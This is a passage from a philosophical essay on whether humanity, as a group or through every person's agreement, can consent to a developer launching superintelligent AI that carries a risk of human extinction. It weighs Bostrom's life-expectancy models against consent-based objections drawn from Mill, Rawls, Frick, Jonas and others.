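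Malaria researchers have faced a similar question about whether a village can consent as a group. Scientists hope to reduce malaria by releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so that it can spread through a wild population. Residents can't individually opt out of exposure to these mosquitoes the way they can refuse to give a blood sample. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* explains that the community as a whole therefore has to decide whether to allow a trial, but that existing guidelines don't make clear how.

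*Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) describes how specialists approached this before any such trial in Africa. They had some experience from the research project Target Malaria, which had already sought communities' permission to release genetically modified sterile males without a gene drive. The participants chose the term "community agreement" over "consent" because, in medicine, "consent" implies individual rights. By "community agreement" they meant permission for the research to proceed on conditions that the researchers and the community have negotiated.

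One of the hardest questions was who belongs to the affected community. Mosquitoes with a gene drive are meant to spread, so that community may grow after the release. Participants suggested a full agreement process at release sites and a less direct one, perhaps through local authorities, in the surrounding areas that researchers would monitor. Choosing who speaks for the community was also difficult. Elders, headmen and elected representatives have recognised authority, but relying on them alone may neglect the concerns of others, such as women. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* recommends safeguards, including checks that people have understood the research and oversight by an ethics committee.

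A village's agreement to a field trial does not settle what researchers owe a resident who objects. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, treats the position of people who do not consent, or are never asked, as an important separate question. But if the trial goes badly, the resident can at least complain, and the village can refuse the next one.

For extinction risk, it is clear who belongs to the group, since everyone alive is part of humanity. But humanity has no recognised spokespeople, no reliable power to refuse, and no outsider to deal with. An Indigenous people uses its collective voice to protect itself against a state or a mining company, and a village uses its own to bargain with researchers. But the developer of a dangerous AI system is part of humanity, and would be using humanity's supposed consent against other members who objected.

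### The separateness of persons

Suppose people built a world federation that met all of List and Pettit's conditions, and that it accepted a 1% risk of extinction in return for longer lives. Its decision would be humanity's decision, but the objection that philosophers call the separateness of persons would still apply.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A prudent individual may accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and Rawls thought utilitarians were wrong to apply the same reasoning to a whole society. Robert Nozick made a similar argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who goes to the dentist suffers some pain to avoid worse pain, and the same person benefits. When a society sacrifices one person for others, no larger being both suffers the loss and enjoys the gain.

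A climber who risks her life doesn't wrong her cells, because they have no plans or fears. The members of a federation, however, have lives of their own. A shipping company may risk its whole existence on a new route because its capital is its own, but a board vote doesn't entitle it to send its crew out in a ship it knows to be unsafe.

Pettit's account of membership strengthens this objection. He held that the members of a group agent must knowingly go along with it, but need not do so voluntarily. A worker who would starve without the job is still part of the company. A group can therefore be an agent even if many of its members had no acceptable alternative to joining. Nobody can leave humanity, and this kind of membership does not provide the free and voluntary consent that Mill's definition requires.

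States sometimes sacrifice their members' lives, most obviously by conscripting soldiers. But defenders of conscription usually argue that it protects other people from an enemy. They treat it as a serious imposition that needs a strong justification, not as a self-regarding risk taken by the state.

If the separateness of persons ruled out every risk that people impose on each other, nobody could build a road. Rawls and Nozick disagreed widely about what a society may ask of its members. The objection still allows the federation to justify the risk to each person who would bear it, but not to substitute its own consent for that justification. Mill was a utilitarian, and Rawls was criticising utilitarianism, but Mill's rule has the same effect here because it requires the consent of the people affected.

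### Does humanity have a welfare of its own?

A defender of the single-agent view might reply that humanity has its own good, which it may pursue at its own risk. *What Is Group Well-Being?* (Wiland 2022) distinguishes four views of how a group's welfare relates to its members' welfare.

On the first view, groups have no welfare. Wiland found this plausible for mere populations, such as a crowd waiting for a shop to open. Each person in the crowd can be better or worse off, but the crowd itself cannot. If humanity is like such a crowd, a gamble with extinction is good or bad only for individual people.

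A second view makes a group's welfare some mathematical function of its members' welfare, such as the total or the average. On this view too, the gamble is with the members' lives, and the function may not show who gains. Wiland discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which one extraordinarily happy man, George, raises the average of an unhappy population. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 50. If a new technology lowers 99 of them to 10 and raises George to 5,000, the average increases from 50 to about 60. The group has benefited by that measure, even though 99 of its 100 members are worse off.

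A group's welfare might also be independent of its members' welfare. Wiland thought this could be true of a company, which may do well by making profits whether or not its staff are happy. If it were true of humanity, humanity might do well by, for example, spreading to other planets while most people were miserable. A defender of the single-agent picture needs this view, because it gives humanity something of its own to gain. But humanity could then gain from a risk that was bad for nearly everybody, which would be a reason to protect people from humanity's decisions. On the remaining view, a group's welfare depends partly on its members' welfare and partly on something else, so the same conflict could arise in a milder form.

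Some philosophers doubt that anything without consciousness can have a welfare. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* defends group welfare against current versions of this objection. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* proposes an intermediate position, in which the good of a species is what benefits its members considered together, including structures that support their lives. Extinction would be bad for humanity on that account too, but largely because of what it would do to human beings.

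Wiland also considered whether the reverse could be true, so that people are worse off simply because a group they belong to is doing badly. A citizen might be worse off because her country is in decline, even if her own income and health stay the same. If something similar is true of humanity, each person would lose more from extinction than their remaining years of life. Even a woman of ninety who expects to die soon would then have a good reason to refuse the risk.

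## Can a better life expectancy for each person replace consent?

If nobody can consent on behalf of everyone, a defender of a dangerous AI project might instead appeal to people's interests, arguing that every living person can expect a longer life with the project than without it. Asking their permission could then seem a formality. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed calculations for such an argument, although he did not claim that they make consent unnecessary.

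### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A bypass operation could kill a patient with advanced heart disease, but without it she might have only months to live, and if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would find cures for all diseases and reverse ageing. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive is going to die anyway, and about 170,000 people die each day.

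His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. After a successful launch, he supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

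(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The limit is so high because the assumed gain in life expectancy is so large. If people could expect only 60 years after a launch, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom also lets the quality of life vary. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to 67%.

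### Discounting, risk aversion and delay

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the limit in the simple model falls from 97% to 44%.

People also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although it wouldn't change their life expectancy. He therefore counts each extra year for a little less than the one before, using a degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. Together with discounting, this lowers the limit to about 35%. This correction is still mild. Leaving discounting aside, someone with that degree of risk aversion and 40 years left would accept a coin toss between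 dying today and living another 102 years, which many people would surely refuse.

Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 50% today and shrinks by a tenth of its remaining size each year. Without discounting, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is in about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. With 3% discounting, it is in 11 years, when the risk is 15%. If the risk starts at 5%, it is best under the formula to launch at once.

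However, the formula overstates how many people would die during the wait. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.8% of humanity a year, because most people alive are not old. With that death rate, the same formula gives a launch date when the risk has fallen to about 6%. That would take about 20 years instead of nine, or somewhat less if we account for today's population ageing.

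In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan in these models is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before general use. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries. He also accepts that better medicine from another source would strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, when the risk would be very small.

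He leaves future generations out of all these models and writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### The old and the young

The figure of 40 years is an average, and any one person's prospects may differ from it. As an illustration, the table applies the same arithmetic to people with different numbers of years left and shows how far apart their limits could be.

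| Years left without a launch | Highest risk worth taking for 60 years | For 1,400 years | For 1,400 years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 99% | 76% |
| 20 | 67% | 99% | 62% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 44% |
| 60 | None | 96% | 34% |

Suppose half of humanity has 20 years left to live and half has 60, and that a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 60 more years. Everyone's life expectancy becomes 48 years, so the older half gains 28 years and the younger half loses 12. The average gain is eight years, but half of humanity would be better off without the launch.

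A defender can answer that if a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life and they do not discount those years, everyone gains at any risk below 96%. That is correct if the only alternative is never to launch. But if the launch can be delayed, people would still disagree about when it should happen, because no date is best for everyone. Suppose the risk is 20% now and would be 7% in ten years. A healthy 25-year-old is very unlikely to die in between, so waiting raises her chance of reaching the long life from 80% to about 92%. For a man with a life expectancy of ten years, waiting lowers that chance from 80% to about 34%.

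Bostrom discusses such conflicts at length and concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are comfortable and secure. A patient's decision about surgery involves no such conflict, because only the patient runs the risk. An early launch chosen by the old and ill would also put the young and well at risk.

Bostrom answers that many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off. The old and the sick have less to lose and cannot wait for better odds, and people in poor countries also tend to have fewer years left, so this weighting favours an earlier launch. Bostrom thinks the objection that a seventy-year-old has already had a full life confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would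 give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

He is probably right that a long life after seventy could be worth a great deal to someone in good health. A government might also be right to put the claims of the dying first. But it would then be exposing the young to danger for other people's sake, so they would not be like a patient who takes a risk for herself.

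### Häggström's reply

Häggström objected in his 2026 essay that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", an omission he thought showed "a shockingly elitist mindset". The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because consent distinguishes surgery from assault, as the philosopher Douglas MacLean notes in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (2012). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medicine moved during the twentieth century from "doctor knows best" to putting patients in charge of their own care. When Bostrom's paper appeared online, one reader remarked that his version of the operation leaves out the patient's wishes, because a utilitarian planner decides whether and when to operate.

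Häggström also complained that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want to hurry for their parents' and grandparents'. Häggström pointed out that this covers only people alive today, whereas he also cares about future generations. A defender of the gamble could say that people who think like this are confused about what they really want, but Häggström regarded that as a kind of paternalism.

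Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the online discussion. He said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct view, all things considered. He suggested it might be one part of a more complex view, and thought its implications were worth working out. He accepted that people do not want the world to end, but thought this preference belonged in a separate analysis that included future generations. He also doubted that voters and governments care much about the distant future, since they spend far more on the present population than on problems such as nuclear waste.

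It is reasonable to study one consideration at a time, and Bostrom says in his title that he is writing about existing people. But existing people also want humanity to continue. Suppose a woman would give up ten years of her life so that her grandchildren could have children. A gamble that raises her life expectancy may still make her worse off. Even a complete account of what she wants would not settle whether anyone may gamble with her life without asking her.

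### Hypothetical consent

A more cautious defender might appeal to hypothetical consent, arguing that people would agree to the gamble if they thought about it clearly. According to Wennberg's *Modeling Hypothetical Consent* (2003), political philosophers have used such arguments since at least the seventeenth century, and these arguments now also appear in medical ethics and court opinions.

MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, considered how to justify central decisions that impose risks on large numbers of people. He thought consent was the most promising justification, and that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency were unlikely to succeed. Since nobody can get actual consent from so many people, he looked at other kinds of consent, and at what a reasonable person would agree to. He described three models of consent, and found that the more a model could justify, the more controversial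 it was.

Few people dispute the use of hypothetical consent in emergency medicine. A surgeon operates on an unconscious accident victim because nearly everyone would want the operation and there is no time to wait for her to wake up. If the surgeon learns that she has refused blood transfusions in the past, he can no longer assume that she would agree to one.

The people whom superintelligence would endanger can be asked whether they consent, and most Americans who answered the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down or pause. Anyone who claims that such people would consent to an immediate launch has to imagine them with different beliefs, perhaps a lower estimate of the danger, or different values, such as a stronger desire to live for a thousand years. The more one changes about them, the less the imagined consent has to do with the actual people.

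The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He allowed that it might still draw attention to reasons for thinking an arrangement fair. If a launch would be good for a person by her own standards, that is a reason in its favour, even without any claim about what she would have agreed to.

### Justifying a risk by each person's prospects

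Some philosophers have tried to use such reasons to justify risks without relying on consent. Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right if one can justify it to each person it affects. They deny that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. Johann Frick extended this theory to risk in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains Frick's proposal and argues against it.

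In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine will save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. If every child receives the second vaccine, about 1,000 will die. Frick would still choose it. Anyone who cared only about a single child, Ann, would accept a 0.1% risk of death to save her from a paralysed leg, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Whatever happens, one can tell each family that the choice was in their own child's best interest at the time.

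Frick's test is the best theoretical support for Bostrom's comparison, because it treats a decision for a million people as a million separate decisions, each for one person. But when applied to extinction, it oddly gives no weight to the difference between losing some people and losing everyone. Each child's prospects would be the same if the second vaccine had a 0.1% chance of killing all million children together.

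The principle also gives a clear answer only when one option is best for every person. Rüger's version requires an option to offer everyone a better prospect than every alternative, and waiting ten years is an alternative to launching now. The examples of the 25-year-old and the man with ten years left show that a launch could fail this requirement even if everyone preferred it to never launching.

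When people's prospects conflict, Frick compares the strength of their individual claims. In one such case, a miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because his claim to escape certain death is stronger than any other miner's claim to a two-point reduction in risk.

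This method could favour a launch. If superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction and otherwise leaves everyone with 60 years to live, a person who now has ten years left gains 38 years of life expectancy, while a person who has 60 years left loses 12. The older person has the stronger claim, and would have it at any risk up to about 42%. A contractualist might reply that the trapped miner and the vaccinated children were already in danger, whereas a launch would put healthy people in new danger. Frick also limits his method. Rüger reports that if there were 1,000 other miners, so that the rescue would kill about 20 of them, Frick would bring in other moral principles and let the trapped man die.

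Rüger thinks we shouldn't compare people's prospects. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate opaque boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, which would kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which would leave those hostages alive but slightly disfigured. Nobody knows who is in which box. Rüger values death at 0, full health at 10 and life with the disfigurement at 9.5. Each hostage's prospects are then worth 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Frick's theory therefore requires you to let one hostage die, although it would forbid this if you knew who was in the ordinary box.

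Another reader put a similar case to Bostrom, in which superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. If a fair lottery picked the survivors, each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The reader thought this horrible, but in one way better than Bostrom's gamble, since 240 million people would survive to continue humanity.

Bostrom replied that his simple model showed only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and that he had never meant it to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery would have very unequal results. These are good replies, but they all depend on something other than each person's life expectancy.

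Judging a policy by its actual outcomes avoids such cases but creates another problem, which *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents as a dilemma. If contractualists accept objections based on actual outcomes, they will find most public policy hard to justify, because almost any large programme harms somebody. If they consider only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

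### One planner's attitude to risk

Economists usually make the cost-benefit calculation from the viewpoint of an imaginary planner who chooses for society. Charles Jones did this for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024). His planner decides how many years to run a powerful AI system. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction.

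The planner should stop when a further year's growth is no longer worth the danger. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States, it is about six years, since economists value a year of life at about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year. This ratio rises as people become richer. The planner should stop when it reaches 10, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk.

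How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. Jones said he made up the yearly risk of 1% for illustration. If it were 2%, the planner should not use the AI in any of these cases.

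The size of the population does not affect the calculation, because everybody shares both the growth and the danger. The planner therefore makes the same choice as a single person with the planner's attitude to risk. Jones recognised that people differ, and that the poor would accept larger gambles than the rich because extra consumption matters more to the poor.

His formulas show how much this could matter. Suppose the planner has a risk aversion of 1 and runs the AI for 40 years, but one citizen has a risk aversion of 2. By her own standards, the planner's choice is as bad as a 22% chance of immediate death with nothing in return, so she would prefer a world without the AI. If the planner stopped after four and a half years, both would be better off than without the AI, but the planner would give up most of the gain he wanted.

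Jones found that even his more risk-averse planners may accept large risks of extinction if AI also lowers ordinary death rates, because extra years of life do not lose their value as fast as extra consumption does. This agrees with Bostrom's result. The case for a large gamble therefore depends heavily on the medical benefits, and on whether people want them as much as the planner assumes.

### A justified risk to other people

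There would be a strong argument for a launch if none of these difficulties arose and the launch would improve every living person's prospects, by that person's own standards, more than any alternative would. The argument would be much stronger than those for most public projects.

The risk would still be other-regarding. A heart patient may refuse an operation that would probably give her ten more years, and a surgeon who operated anyway would wrong her even if she lived to be ninety. The expected benefit is a reason to offer her the operation, but the surgeon needs her consent to perform it. Mill's consent clause makes no exception for people who stand to gain. The developer in this example would have a justification for endangering people who had not agreed, as a government may have for building a road on which some people will die.

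Those people could ask where the 1,400-year figure comes from, who estimated the risk, and why the launch cannot wait until the system is safer. If the answers were poor, society could stop the launch.

Even if a risk is justified, the people it harms may be owed compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation, and that a theory based only on people's prospects before the risk is taken cannot explain why. A government can pay the family of a child injured by a vaccine. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a developer would have to provide any compensation it owed for the risk before the launch.

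## What if every living person agreed?

In the cases so far, anyone who took an extinction risk had to justify it to people who refused. Now suppose a developer announces that its new system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise give people very long and healthy lives. Every living person understands the offer and accepts it without pressure.

Every living person could validly agree to a risk of extinction only if there were no children, because children cannot give valid consent. Nobody would have had a baby for about 18 years, so humanity could never fully pass the consent test while it was still reproducing. The case is still worth considering, because if taking the risk would be wrong even with everyone's consent, then lack of consent is not the only thing wrong with it in our world.

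If every living person agreed to a risk of human extinction, Mill's definition and his passage on mutual agreement would make that risk self-regarding, unless people not yet born count as affected third parties who have not agreed. If they do count, no risk of human extinction could be self-regarding.

Even if we leave the unborn aside, classifying the gamble as self-regarding does not settle whether it would be permissible. Some philosophers hold that people can act wrongly without wronging anybody, and on their view a gamble that everyone accepted might be self-regarding and still wrong.

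### A childless end

Humanity could die out without anyone being killed. If everybody freely decided not to have children, the last person would die about 120 years later. Would anyone have done anything wrong?

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is the state that follows. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think that only the process can be bad. On this view, the murder of 8 billion people would be the worst crime in history, for the same reasons that make any murder bad. But if humanity died out because everyone freely chose not to have children, nobody would be wronged, since people do no wrong by making that choice.

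Philosophers have reached this conclusion from different starting points. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian when he wrote about the question, thought morality requires us to make people happy but doesn't require us to create more happy people, and he found no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued from Scanlon's contractualism that if a way of dying out had no unwelcome effects on anyone alive, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. David Benatar believes that coming into existence is always a harm, and he would like humanity to die out, but by having no more children rather than by killing people.

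Extinction would still be hard on the people who lived through it, even if it came about because everyone stopped having children. Eighty years after the last birth, every survivor would be at least 80, with nobody younger to nurse them or repair the power lines. The youngest would suffer most, and if they had not agreed to extinction, Finneron-Burns's condition would not hold.

### The difference between dying out and being killed

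Even if people may make extinction certain by having no children, it doesn't follow that they may accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Extinction through childlessness need not shorten anyone's life. If the catastrophe happened, 8 billion people who wanted to live would die, and if they had 40 years left on average, they would lose 320 billion years of life in total.

They accepted the chance of dying, but they did not choose to die, any more than a climber chooses to fall. Someone with an equivalence view can say that nobody has wronged them, since they agreed to the risk. But the deaths would still be harms, so on this view the gamble would have to be worth an expected 80 million early deaths. If humanity instead ended because people stopped having children, nobody would have to die early.

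Each couple also decides for themselves whether to have children, and their choice does not stop their neighbours from having a baby. If a few thousand people changed their minds, humanity might continue. They would have decades to reconsider, because a girl born on the last day of births could become a mother 40 years later. The 1% gamble, however, exposes everyone to the same risk, and people may not be able to stop the system once it is running.

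The two choices also require different amounts of trust. People who decide against having children know that humanity will end if everyone does the same, while people who accept the gamble have to rely on someone's estimate that the risk is 1% and not 20%. An equivalence view therefore supports a childless end much more firmly than the gamble, because its support for the gamble depends on how well informed everyone's consent is.

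### Jonas on staking the existence of mankind

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, would have rejected the gamble even if everyone had agreed to it. In the first chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984), he allows people to risk their own lives but not the life of humanity. He thought Achilles was entitled to choose a short life of famous deeds over a long and obscure one, but added that this choice assumed later generations would be there to tell the story.

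In the second chapter, Jonas argues that all human action involves an element of gambling, but that the existence of man as a whole must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He thought that an individual's right to suicide was open to discussion, but that mankind had no such right. He argued that nobody could obtain future humanity's consent to its own non-existence, and that we would have to reject such consent even if we could assume it.

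Jonas did accept that a person may sometimes stake everything other people have. *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, a selection of passages from the German edition, includes his condition that the purpose must be to avert the greatest evil, not to bring about the greatest good. He thought the great ventures of technology fail this condition because they aim to improve on what people already have. A defender of Bostrom's surgery comparison would answer that death from old age is a very great evil, and that superintelligence might avert it.

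Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, had already doubted that ending ageing would be a gain. If nobody died, there could be hardly any births, so hardly anyone would be seeing the world for the first time. He admitted to a "noticeable bias" on the subject and said he was not offering a verdict. His argument might not console someone dying at 30. But even if Jonas had counted ordinary death as the greatest evil, his exception would not have covered the gamble, because he ruled out staking the existence of mankind for any purpose.

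### The premise behind Jonas's rule

Jonas knew he could not get this rule from the usual sources. Under Kant's test, a principle is acceptable only if everyone could act on it without contradiction. In the 1972 lecture, Jonas pointed out that we can think without contradiction that humanity will end, or that people now alive might secure their happiness through the non-existence of later generations. He concluded that the duty to prevent this "can only be metaphysical".

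In *Responsibility*, Chernilo (2017) explains the metaphysics that Jonas later supplied. Every living thing works to stay alive, so its own life is a good for it. Jonas inferred that nature contains real purposes and real values. He thought it self-evident that having purposes is better than having none, and concluded that we ought to prefer existence to nothingness. Human beings are special in this argument because, as far as we know, only they can take responsibility for anything, including other species. If they disappeared, there would be no morality left in the world, so their first duty is to ensure that beings with duties continue to exist.

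A fox's struggle to survive shows that its life is good for the fox, but not that there ought to be foxes. Foxes would also outlive an extinction that killed only human beings, so there would still be purposes in nature. The argument then rests on human responsibility, but that does not show that there ought to be people either. People who make promises ought to keep them, but nobody has to make promises so that there will be some to keep. Similarly, if there were no people, no duty would go unperformed.

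Jonas openly admitted this weakness in an endnote that Dinneen highlights. There Jonas calls the axiom about purpose "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem" because it exploits people's spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives. Dinneen takes this as a sign that Jonas was writing partly to persuade the public, out of political urgency. Most readers do share the preference. The people in the unanimous case may share it too, since they have accepted only a 1% risk of extinction. But they have weighed that preference against a much longer life and chosen to take the risk, and appealing to the preference cannot show that they weighed it wrongly.

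A more modest version of Jonas's rule does not need the metaphysics. He advised people to give more weight to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss, because technology increases our power to act faster than our power to foresee the results. That is sensible advice for people who have just agreed to a 1% risk, because they could all be wrong about the number. But it is a reason to demand better evidence, and it would be much weaker if the evidence were good.

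If Jonas was right about the duty, the gamble would be wrong but still self-regarding in Mill's sense, because the duty is not owed to any assignable person. Jonas wrote that a benign tyranny might become necessary to prevent ecological ruin, though Dinneen reads this as a warning meant to make people change willingly while they still could. If everyone had agreed to the launch, however, only someone who had since changed their mind would compel the others to stop.

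### Jaspers on freedom and survival

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers was less sure than Jonas that survival must come first. In his 1958 book on the atomic bomb, *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen*, he warned that nuclear war could end human life and that totalitarian rule could end the kind of life that is worth living. He held that a free life is more than mere existence, and that people could risk even the life of all mankind for freedom. Compton, the Manhattan Project physicist, took the opposite view.

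Jaspers did not recommend nuclear war, and he gave no rule for deciding when freedom would justify the risk. He hoped that people could escape the choice by changing how they thought. Seeburger (2025), in *Nuclear Echoes*, translates several passages in which Jaspers denies that technical skill or ordinary politics can settle whether humanity will survive. Jaspers wanted people to turn from calculating intellect to what he called reason, a deeper kind of reflection that would also change how they acted. *Nuclear existentialism* describes a broader group of thinkers who saw fear of the bomb as a condition for fully realising human freedom.

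Jaspers's question makes a unanimous gamble easier to understand. If everyone alive faced permanent slavery and preferred a 1% risk of death, it would be harsh to tell them that they must live as slaves because the species has to continue. But it is a large assumption that the slavery would be permanent. The Soviet Union, which Jaspers had in mind, collapsed 33 years after his book appeared, and the people who had lived under it could start again, which nobody could do after an extinction.

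Jaspers was also not writing about unanimous consent, since in a nuclear crisis a few leaders would decide for everybody else. The AI gamble differs in another way too, because people who turned down the offer of longer lives would go on living much as they do now.

### The value of humanity itself

Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) compares two answers to the question of why humanity should survive. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave an answer of this kind in the nineteenth century, when he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The other answer, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to this value.

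Frick's answer has an advantage for people who accept what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the view that creating an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. This view seems to imply that it would be no loss if humanity ended because people stopped having children. On Frick's account, someone can accept neutrality and still have a reason to want humanity to continue, much as someone can want a language to survive without wanting it to have as many speakers as possible.

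The intuition of neutrality also faces an objection from John Broome, which Frick discusses. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can stop real harms from making an outcome worse overall. Suppose an extinction kills 8 billion people and also prevents trillions of births. If the missing births make extinction and survival impossible to rank, we can no longer say that extinction is worse, even though it kills 8 billion people.

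If Frick is right about final value, there would still be a reason to preserve humanity even if everyone agreed otherwise, because that reason does not depend on anyone objecting. But the reason would not make their agreement invalid. If the last 20 speakers of a language all decided to switch to another one to get better jobs, something valuable would be lost. A linguist could beg them to reconsider, but nobody would have the right to force them to keep speaking it.

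The reason also has to be weighed against others, and its strength is unclear. It might even favour launching an AI system. Suppose humanity faces a 2% chance of extinction this century from war and disease, and the system would remove that danger but add a 1% risk. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should then want the system launched.

*‘Humanity’* criticizes Frick for treating humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up. One example is Frick's scenario in which each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of those before it. Frick says that the species would survive, but that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. The criticism is fair if Frick has to treat humanity as something with interests of its own, a view that raised problems for the claim that humanity could consent as a single body. But on a simpler reading of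 his scenario, the generations lose their shared history and culture, and a culture can be valuable without being an agent or having a welfare.

The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also exist, but he expects them eventually to favour ending the species sooner. On his account, unanimous agreement would matter a great deal. If I want humanity to continue mainly because I love my grandchildren and want someone to finish my work, I have presumably considered this before accepting the gamble. Frick's reason, by contrast, would remain even if nobody cared about it.

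### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Mill put one limit on what people may do by agreement. In chapter V of *On Liberty*, he approved of the rule that a contract to become a slave is void, so that neither law nor public opinion enforces it. We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone because we respect their liberty, and because the choice is evidence that they want the result or can at least bear it. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide about his own life. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free", and added that this reasoning applies far more widely.

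Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery may not rule out a gamble with extinction, even though extinction would end all future liberty. Death ends a person's liberty at least as completely as slavery does, yet Mill let people run deadly risks, such as knowingly crossing the unsafe bridge. A rule against every act that might end liberty would forbid that crossing too.

One way to reconcile the two examples is to say that the slave is certain to lose his liberty, whereas the man on the bridge only might. On this view, a gamble with a 1% risk of extinction is like the bridge, because it leaves a 99% chance that people will keep their liberty, and in the developer's offer they would keep it for much longer. The slavery argument would then apply only to a plan that was almost sure to kill everyone.

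Mill may instead have been troubled that the slave goes on living with wishes that his master overrides. The dead have no wishes to override, so on this reading extinction itself is not much like slavery. But the years between a launch and a possible catastrophe might be, because people could spend them wanting to be released from what they had agreed to.

On either reading, it makes little difference that the gamble could end everyone's liberty at once. No one's liberty outlasts their life, so the total loss is the sum of the losses each person has accepted. There is a further loss only if it matters in itself whether free beings exist, as Jonas or Frick might think.

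### Changing one's mind

Mill's mutual agreement is straightforward only while nobody changes their mind, and among billions of people someone soon would. Suppose 6 billion adults have all agreed, and each has a one in a billion chance of changing their mind on any given day. On average, six would do so each day, and the chance of unanimity lasting one day would be about 1 in 400. A developer that needed a month to prepare the launch could expect about 180 withdrawals.

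Mill thought that people should usually keep their commitments, but he doubted that any contract, except one about money or money's worth, should leave a person with no right to back out. Someone who leaves an expedition may owe the others the cost of her unused place, but she has no duty to stay and be killed. So if one person withdraws before the launch, going ahead would expose her to a risk without her consent, and the risk would become other-regarding.

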